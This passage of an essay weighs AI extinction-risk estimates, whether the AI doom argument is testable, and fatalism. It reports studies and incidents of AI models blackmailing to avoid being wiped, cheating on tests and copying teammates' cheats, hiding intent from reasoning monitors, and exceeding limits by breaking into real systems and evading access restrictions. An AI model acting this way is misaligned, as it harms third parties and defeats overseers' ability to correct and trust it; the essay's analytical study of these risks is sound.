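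The newest figures come from the same institute's expert panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a reader deciding what to worry about, these figures are more informative than a single P(doom) because they show how much the estimated risk depends on the pace of progress. Combining them using the panel's reported odds of rapid progress could be misleading. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that an earlier wave asked what share of panelists would later describe progress as rapid, but its report presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress.

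Probability estimates also depend on what counts as a "catastrophe". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and Carlsmith notes that Hurricane Katrina alone cost about $160 billion. The panel's figures are therefore not necessarily more alarming than the estimate of 5% by 2070.

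### From effectively zero to 99 percent

Individuals disagree even more than groups do. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the same award, in 2023 and 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has given an estimate above 95%.

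In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought the odds were roughly even if companies continue as fast as possible. He hoped the true risk was lower, because governments might intervene.

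Christiano gave other figures that month. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of them. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave one chance in three that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. These figures are compatible, since a system able to overthrow a government might not do it. But a listener who hears "a coin flip", "one in three" and "10%" in the same month could easily think that Christiano keeps changing his mind. Words alone would be more misleading, as Wells's subtitle shows. "AI will probably kill most of us" is much stronger than an even chance of a takeover in which Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die".

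### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give estimates of this risk no weight. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that nobody has the evidence to estimate this one.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these involved anyone losing control of a machine more capable than themselves. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any on record because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. No tested theory of this kind covers AI. In his report, for example,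 Carlsmith gives sensible reasons for thinking his third premise more or less likely, but none of them yields a probability of 40% rather than 25%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary predictions shows almost nothing about how well a forecaster predicts rare events, so it cannot make up for a lack of data and theory. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but showing that the first was better would take about a hundred million predictions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

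They add that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and that in some circles a high P(doom) shows commitment to the cause. The Harvard audience suggests such selection can be strong. Selection can't account for everything, though, because they say the forecasting community also attracts people worried about AI, yet the superforecasters' median was about eight times lower than the experts'.

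Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in defense of forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argued that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who is right about AI progress. Such tracking has begun. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast for AI research benchmarks mostly right. Three-quarters of that group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, so forecasters who worry about AI can predict its progress well. But predicting a test score is a different skill from predicting whether people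 lose control of AI, so these results do not refute the argument about rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who trusts these numbers at all should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the experts', because forecasters had done better in past research. The tournament result weakens that suggestion, since the superforecasters have so far not done better than the experts.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, they cannot be confident in their essay's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle about who must justify a policy, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Carlsmith makes the related point that people who make decisions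 about the future are betting on what will happen, whether or not they state probabilities.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth in a world of 8 billion people. At the experts' 3%, it would save 24 million lives on average. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would save about 3 million. Either figure would justify a very expensive policy, so the gap between them matters less here than its size suggests. At one in a million, however, the policy would save 800 lives, and a government might do better to spend the money on road safety. No track record can establish whether the risk is close to the two groups' estimates or to one in a million. Some people also count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, in which case almost any probability justifies almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare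 this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

The other weak point in this calculation is the cut of a tenth. A second reader noted that an astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if people did nothing about it, then ask how much a defense would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable even without regulation, since customers want products that do as they are told. A P(doom) usually includes a guess about how hard people will try to reduce the risk, so a government cannot tell from it what one more regulation would achieve.

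### Near certainty

If Soares's 95% were the product of Carlsmith's six premises, each would have to be about 99% likely. On the survival-stories scheme, each of the four safeguards would have only about a 1% chance of working, including the research ban that Soares campaigns for. The title of his book suggests a more coherent reading, in which the 95% applies only if someone builds a superintelligence. That condition rules out both plateaus, the safeguards that keep superintelligence from being built, so his claim is that alignment and oversight together have less than a 5% chance of saving anyone.

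That is still a very confident claim, but it is specific. An engineer can challenge it by showing that an alignment method is likely to work on systems more capable than today's, and Soares would then have to lower his number or explain why the method will fail. Heidegger said that no commission could direct history in the atomic age, but he didn't list any commissions or explain why one kind might do better than another, so an engineer had nothing comparable to challenge.

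A probability estimate, high or low, is open to argument only if the person giving it can explain what it depends on. Someone who says 95% and would keep saying it however well alignment research went is making a prophecy. So is someone who says 5% out of politeness and cannot name a premise they doubt. Soares's figure is open to argument to the extent that he can say which safeguards he expects to fail and why, and the same is true of Carlsmith's much lower figure.

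## Whether the AI risk argument can be tested

Soares may be able to explain why he expects the safeguards to fail, but he should also say what he would expect to see if he were wrong. The classical authors did this badly. Suppose a city closes its center to cars. If the plan collapses, a follower of Ellul can say that technique has escaped human control. If the plan works, the follower can say that technique has taken over another part of life, since the planners succeeded by surveying journeys and modeling traffic. Heidegger's theory also fits both results, since he saw the wish to control technology as part of the same urge to master everything. Either result can be taken to confirm these theories, so by Popper's standard neither result tests them.

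Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same complaint about the best-known argument that AI will kill everyone. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they say at the start, their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world.

### The book and the complaint

Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about AI long before today's language models existed. The book argues that intelligence gave humans their power over other species and that machines could become far more intelligent than humans. Engineers train such machines by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve its score, and they cannot yet determine the resulting goals by examining the system's inner workings. An AI that learns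 to paint a barn red might end up wanting smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Ancestors who liked energy-rich food left more children, so natural selection favored that taste, but nobody studying those ancestors could have predicted ice cream. People also invented contraception, which lets them satisfy an evolved sex drive without having the children that led natural selection to favor it. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly unlike ours. They argue that the AI would pursue those preferences at humanity's expense and would win.

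Barnett and colleagues object that the chapter defending this claim contains a long dialogue between two aliens and a parable about an imaginary AI company, but almost no research. They ask for a theory that predicts something about existing AI systems. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, which would be unreasonable.

The closest thing they found was a list of six kinds of evidence in the book's online appendix:

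- Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, blackmailed people and schemed.
- Several companies' models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

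Yudkowsky and Soares think the listed behaviors are what one would expect from AI systems with "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that every one of them is distinctly human, including antisemitism like Hitler's. They think "human drives" explain the behaviors better, and add that such behavior is rare.

The labels "human" and "alien" are too imprecise to settle much. Nearly anything a model trained on human writing does will have a human precedent, so almost any list of its drives could be called human. S.K., who replied to the essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, offers a better candidate for an alien drive, the fixation on spirals that some chatbots developed. But the danger does not depend on alien drives. As a reader of Barnett and colleagues pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum, a single human with superhuman abilities would also be dangerous, because that person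 would probably have selfish aims. Barnett and colleagues have a fair reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who favor making humans more intelligent, but it doesn't apply to someone who would distrust both enhanced humans and superhuman AI.

They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act on a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Another reader replied that engineers can change every number in the network but do not know what values to choose. In practice they pick a fairly simple scoring rule and see what works. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes how closely a trained model's goals will match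 the intended ones, and experiments are a better guide to that than either comparison.

### Symmetry and a small calculation

Millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody, which Barnett and colleagues count as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence of what a chatbot would do with more power. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies plans to poison the office, which is consistent with the cookies but which nobody has a reason to believe.

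The cookie example works because people know a great deal about coworkers, nearly all of whom are harmless. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could have taken over but didn't. S.K. adds that no current model could survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking them.

Defenders of the AI argument also say that if the pessimist's forecast is untestable, so is the optimist's. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI systems to become more capable and more independent, but only one expects this to end in catastrophe. Until the end, nothing that happens can refute one forecast without refuting the other. The pessimist may still have made risky predictions that conflicted with other views, such as the view that AI would remain a passive tool.

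This is a good answer to anyone who treats optimism as the view that needs no evidence, but it is less help to someone who is nearly certain of disaster. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike can tell people where to point a telescope tonight. If Yudkowsky and Soares understand intelligence well enough to be almost sure of disaster, they should be able to make some unusual predictions about what will happen before it. Carlsmith, who put the risk somewhere above 10%, claims much less insight, so he can be expected to make fewer such predictions.

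Reward hacking is not unusual enough to test the AI risk argument. A commenter on the forum traced it to a 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew that literature could have predicted that AI agents would cheat, whether or not they expected AI to cause human extinction.

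An illustrative calculation shows how much such evidence is worth. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.2 to the thesis that companies using present methods will lose control of a powerful AI system. The reader then learns that today's agents often cheat. If the thesis is true, the chance of seeing this is 0.9. If it is false, the chance is still 0.6, because textbook reinforcement learning also leads people to expect cheating. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

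(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.27

With these invented numbers, the reader's estimate rises from 20% to 27%, so the evidence is relevant to the thesis but doesn't settle it. Five independent findings of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 65%, but five reports of coding agents cheating are hardly independent.

If the reader had instead learned that agents almost never cheat, the same assumptions would have lowered the probability to about 6%. Anyone who treats cheating as evidence for the thesis must also treat its absence as evidence against it. A thesis is strictly untestable if every possible observation is equally likely whether the thesis is true or false, so that no observation changes its probability.

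Yudkowsky and Soares can defend giving bad behavior more weight than good behavior, since companies train models to be pleasant and blackmail is therefore more surprising. But if no amount of good behavior in unfamiliar situations could lower their estimate of the risk, they would repeat the fault of Horkheimer and Adorno, who thought resistance to enlightenment only strengthened it.

### Does good training carry over?

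Anthropic's researchers have tested part of the dispute about upbringing and evolution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional situations that tempt a model to act unethically. In one, Claude learns that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average.

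Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice also lowered the rate to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in them was never tempted. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its conduct.

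This result favors the optimists. If a model's goals bore no predictable relation to its training, lessons about advising people should not have stopped it from blackmailing them. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers suspect that Claude had been drawing on science fiction from early in its training. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. That fits "human drives", or at least drives from human stories, better than alien ones.

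The same experiments support a more modest version of the pessimists' claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on temptations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A company that looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about their intended values, then put both through the same further training, and found that the models could end up with different values. Good examples alone therefore do not determine what a model learns, but developers can also influence this through such documents.

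Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work on much more capable models. A skeptic might add that the model could simply have become better at recognizing a test.

### Cheating alone and in company

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

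Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

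Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A company that tests each agent separately could therefore badly underestimate how much a team of them will cheat. But the results do not suggest that cheating is inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. In another experiment, one dishonest teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a new problem. Vaid planted the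 first cheat in most of his experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test, so his percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat at work.

The agents' behavior also looks rather human. They often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted earlier, much as people break a rule more readily after seeing others get away with it. This supports Barnett and colleagues' account of where the behavior comes from, but it should do little to reassure a company with thousands of agents sharing their work.

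Cheating rates differ greatly between models. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents built on three OpenAI models saw a team record that contained no accepted cheats, one or three. The table gives the share that cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

All three models cheated far more after a single accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Its result shows that present methods don't make this kind of cheating unavoidable. But the ranking of models may depend on the test. Vaid cites a 2026 finding by Hu and colleagues that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. It is also hard to establish whether a low cheating rate means good conduct everywhere. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk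 should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's alignment or only taught it to do well on alignment tests.

### What agents did on real websites

Incidents outside the laboratory are less artificial than these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

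More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which evaluators switch off some safeguards. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as severe. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

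Neither figure is a general rate of misconduct. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone, while in the 43 runs it was asked to hack and had internet access. An optimist can accurately cite the first figure and a pessimist the second.

These incidents are evidence that agents will cross a boundary that blocks an assigned task, which is one part of instrumental convergence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This behavior is dangerous in a different way from that of a model with a secret goal of its own.

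### What METR could not rule out

Companies also make claims that need testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment. It also argued that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone unnoticed. One limitation it listed was that models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believed.

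Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophic harm being low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

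The evidence of mid-2026 therefore gave fairly good grounds for thinking that these models could not cause a catastrophe, but little reason to think they would never cause one if they were able to. Reassurance based on what models cannot do stops holding as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for AI that automates AI research.

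The complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster from a theory nobody can check therefore also applies to AI companies when they promise safety based on tests that might not detect the danger. Cotra writes that the companies do not make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a more powerful system would try to escape control.

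### Premise by premise

Separating the premises makes the charge of untestability easier to judge, because researchers can already check several of them.

| Premise | What would count against it | Can researchers test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed scoring leads agents to cheat | Agents that earn reward by cheating in training still do honest work | Yes. Cheating is common, but rates vary enormously between models |
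| Good behavior in training does not determine the goal a system learns | Even narrow training reliably improves behavior in very different situations | Yes, by its effects. Some training carries over well and some does not |
| Agents seek access and resist correction when this helps with a task | Agents respect limits even when breaking them would help | Partly. Agents have crossed real boundaries, but the shutdown cases are fictional |
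| A system can defeat the safeguards around it | A model that is trying to get past them repeatedly fails | Yes, for a particular model and set of safeguards, and only until either changes |
| Methods that work on weaker systems will fail on one that could take over | They keep working on such a system | Only indirectly, before such a system exists |

The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends most on the last premise, that engineers will get only one try. They argue that people can correct their mistakes only until an AI system is able to overpower humanity. Any mistake that remains at that point is fatal, and nobody can have tested a method under those conditions beforehand.

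Barnett and colleagues doubt that such a sharp line exists. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time at similar intermediate levels of power, when people could observe failures and fix them. They cite OpenAI's models, which became far more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 through trial and error, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

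But trial and error can hide faults as well as repair the ones people notice. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to, so an engineer watching only the monitor would have recorded an improvement.

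Researchers can look for this pattern as models become more capable. If Kutasov and colleagues' advice training keeps working with each new generation, including on tests the models cannot recognize as tests, pessimists should lower their estimates of the risk. If each generation needs new methods because the old ones have stopped working or have taught the models concealment, optimists should raise theirs. Neither result would show what a system does when it really could take over and knows that it could.

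Yudkowsky and Soares think slow progress would not help much. They compare it to enslaving young dragons, which will roast their keeper when they grow up, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about dragons. The comparison also assumes that the keeper learns nothing useful in the meantime, which is the point in dispute.

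## Fatalism and conditional warning

Yudkowsky and Soares's dragon comparison can sound fatalistic, because nothing the keeper does once he has enslaved the young dragons makes any difference. But he could have left them alone. People who accuse technological pessimists of fatalism often overlook this kind of detail and run three claims together:

- Harm will come whatever people do.
- Harm will come if people carry on as they are.
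- Harm will come because people will in fact carry on.

A doctor who tells a smoker "You'll ruin your lungs whatever you do" is being fatalistic and gives the patient no reason to quit. "You'll ruin your lungs if you keep smoking" is a conditional warning, meant to get the patient to quit. "You'll ruin your lungs, because I know you and you won't quit" adds to that warning a prediction that the patient won't quit. The prediction is very gloomy, but the patient can still prove it wrong by quitting.

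A conditional warning about AI depends on facts about AI systems and their safeguards, but predicting inaction requires knowing how companies and governments behave. An engineer who knows a great deal about training AI systems may therefore have no special insight into whether governments will agree to a treaty.

### What the older authors expected

In his foreword to the 1964 American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul tried to answer the charge of fatalism. He wrote that things would go as he described if people did not assert themselves and nothing unforeseen intervened. He compared himself to a physician who gives a prognosis knowing that something may upset it. If everyone settled for a comfortable, well-adapted life, the pressures he described would become inescapable. He said the book was a call to the sleeper to awake.

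Ellul's warning is conditional. The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the English edition, agreed that Ellul had not written a "sociological apocalypse", though he also described the rule of technique as "irreversible". Ellul's condition was that his readers wake up, which gave them little idea of what to do. A smoker told to quit knows what that means, but nobody could have said whether a particular trade union or parliament had woken up. Ellul's translator, John Wilkinson, praised him for pushing his analysis to the limit, and remarked that other authors generally end optimistically, with a chapter on what is to be done. Such a chapter would have made Ellul's condition much more useful.

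Heidegger found hope in a line by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, who wrote that where there is danger, a "saving power" grows too. Heidegger thought that people who recognize enframing as one way of seeing things have begun to see that there could be others, and he looked to art for an example. So he did not regard the outcome as settled, but he gave no conditional warning either, because he denied that anything people did could directly counter the danger.

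Anders is the clearest case of conditional warning. In Compact, Robert Bellafiore explains that Anders blamed both faith in progress and despair for people's failure to act on the nuclear threat, since people who believe the world must keep getting better cannot imagine its end, and people who believe humanity is worthless see no reason to prevent it. Anders thought people could hold the danger off, but "only by daily repeated acts", because nobody can unlearn how to make a bomb. He wrote that, unlike the religious prophets who had hoped for the end of the world, he feared it and was an apocalyptic only in order to be wrong.

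### Jonas and the bad forecast

Jonas turned this attitude into a rule, which he called the heuristics of fear. He argued that when humanity's existence is at stake and forecasts conflict, people should give priority to the bad forecast. He called the rule a heuristic because fear helps people discover what they value, much as someone may notice how much they care about a friend when the friend falls ill. Distant harms don't frighten anyone by themselves, so he thought people had a duty to imagine them and let themselves be affected.

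He gave several reasons for the priority. A vast technological project can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, and it is hard to correct once it gathers momentum. A gambler may stake his own money, but nobody has the right to stake all of humanity. The promise of a much better world could not justify that bet either, since people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

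Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, uses Jonas's rule to defend Yudkowsky. He argues that people should restrain the development of AI until they have enough data to dismiss the bad forecasts. He also applies the charge of fatalism to opponents of restraint. He replaces the division between technophobes and technophiles with one between critics who want limits and dogmatists who resign themselves to unlimited growth. He quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on the familiar argument that if one company slows down, another will speed up. An executive who argues this way treats the outcome as settled and uses that as a reason to go faster.

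Jonas's rule helps less when both choices come with a frightening forecast. Someone might fear that without advanced AI, people will fail to stop an engineered pandemic. People then cannot use the rule to choose between the two fears without estimating how likely each is, which Jonas had hoped to avoid. Henriques's standard of proof is also a problem if engineers get only one try, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, because waiting for enough data might mean waiting forever. A person can defend a permanent ban, but should say that they want one.

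### Treating the catastrophe as fixed

Jonas assumed that people who took a bad forecast seriously would act on it. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who learned from both Jonas and Anders, was less sure. In his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, he argued that people can know a catastrophe is coming without believing it, and that they live as if it won't happen as long as it is only a possibility. His remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future so that people will act to avert it.

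Dupuy illustrates this with a story by Anders. Noah, tired of his warnings being ignored, puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that he is mourning them because they will die in a flood the next day. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that Noah's prediction will become false.

The obvious objection is that the carpenter's work on the ark can save people only if their deaths are not fixed. Dupuy answered that the picture of the future has to be repellent and believable enough to make people prevent it, barring an accident. His model was nuclear deterrence, in which war always remains possible and the fear of it helps keep the peace. This is a reasonable account of deterrence, but it leaves the catastrophe unlikely rather than fixed.

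Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody worries about it, and that people work harder to prevent it when they hear a higher risk announced, so that announcing a risk of *p* changes the true risk to 0.5 − 0.45*p*. Announcing 50% lowers the risk to 27.5%, so the forecast is wrong because people listened. But the forecaster can still be accurate by announcing about 34%, the solution to *p* = 0.5 − 0.45*p*, because people then do just enough to lower the risk to that number.

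Now suppose that people do nothing unless they hear a figure of at least 40%, and that they then cut the risk to 5%. No single number is accurate in this case, because announcing 50% lowers the risk to 5%, while announcing 5% leaves it at 50%. Noah faces this problem, but he could say "50% if you do nothing and 5% if you act", which is accurate whatever the crowd decides and still gives them a reason to act.

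### When nothing happens

Another drawback of conditional warnings is that when one works, the disaster never arrives and people conclude that there was no danger. Jonas thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists when their predictions don't come true, since their warnings may have prevented the disaster.

Soares gave the Y2K bug as a modern example in an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Some people now remember the bug as a panic about nothing. Soares replies that programmers noticed the problem and put enormous effort into fixing it in time.

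Nothing happens after a false alarm either, so a quiet outcome cannot show whether a warning was false or prevented the harm. There was better evidence about Y2K. Programmers could set the clock forward on a test machine and watch a program fail. Skeptics could point to countries such as Italy, which prepared much less and had few serious problems. The fault was therefore real, but some of the spending may have been unnecessary.

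If governments banned superintelligence and humanity survived, nobody would have a test machine or an unprepared country to examine for evidence that the ban had been necessary. Critics would say it had delayed new medicines for no reason, and supporters could not prove them wrong. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues more broadly that claims about extinction are unverifiable because nobody would survive to confirm them. That rules out confirmation afterward, but researchers can already test several premises of the AI argument.

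### The "if" in the title

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional sentence, and Soares told Mounk, "I am not saying it is inevitable." Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's researchers also make their warning conditional in *The Problem* (2024), where they expect an unprecedented catastrophe "if smarter-than-human AI is developed this decade". The title of Soares's September 2026 essay for Zeteo, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, also implies that the catastrophe can be prevented.

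He has compared humanity to passengers in a vehicle racing toward a cliff while the driver sleeps, with time left to wake him. The image is close to Ellul's, but this driver will know to brake once he wakes. Braking here means not building a superintelligence. The comparison makes the outcome look more certain, and stopping look easier, than they are. People disagree about what a superintelligence would do, and several companies and governments are developing AI, each of which may keep going if the others stop.

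Soares's warning also applies only for a limited time. He thinks people could still shut down AI development, but that this gets harder as powerful chips spread around the world. He would expect it to be too late by the time an AI beats the best human at every mental task, thinks a thousand times faster, and runs on computers nobody knows about. The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025) records another comparison of his, to a plane without landing gear, which people can refuse to board only while it is on the ground. If he is right, a conditional warning is correct today, but fatalism would be correct after that point. Ellul similarly wrote of pressures turning into inevitabilities, but he did not say how people could recognize the change.

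Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left. If AI is the only danger he has in mind, and he still thinks, as his earlier estimate suggests, that a superintelligence would be about 95% likely to kill everyone, he must believe there is at least a 53% chance that somebody will build one within ten years, since 0.53 × 0.95 is about 0.5. He would then be predicting that people probably won't stop AI development, which helps explain why he doesn't save for retirement. He could make that prediction and still think that a treaty would work.

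*Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) recalls assurances from about ten years earlier that nobody would ever let an advanced AI onto the internet and that trained gatekeepers would check everything it wrote. Companies then connected their systems to the internet as soon as they could. This is a fair warning against relying on promises of future caution. But those systems were weak and useful, so the example doesn't establish what governments would do about one they believed could kill their citizens.

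### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's post of April 1, 2022, which announced that MIRI had a new "Death with Dignity" strategy, is the hardest case for anyone who denies that AI pessimists are fatalists. He called survival "unattainable" and wrote that doubling humanity's chances would only take them from 0% to 0%. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world perhaps a year later. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that despite the April Fools' Day date, the post was joking only in its title and its answer to the last question.

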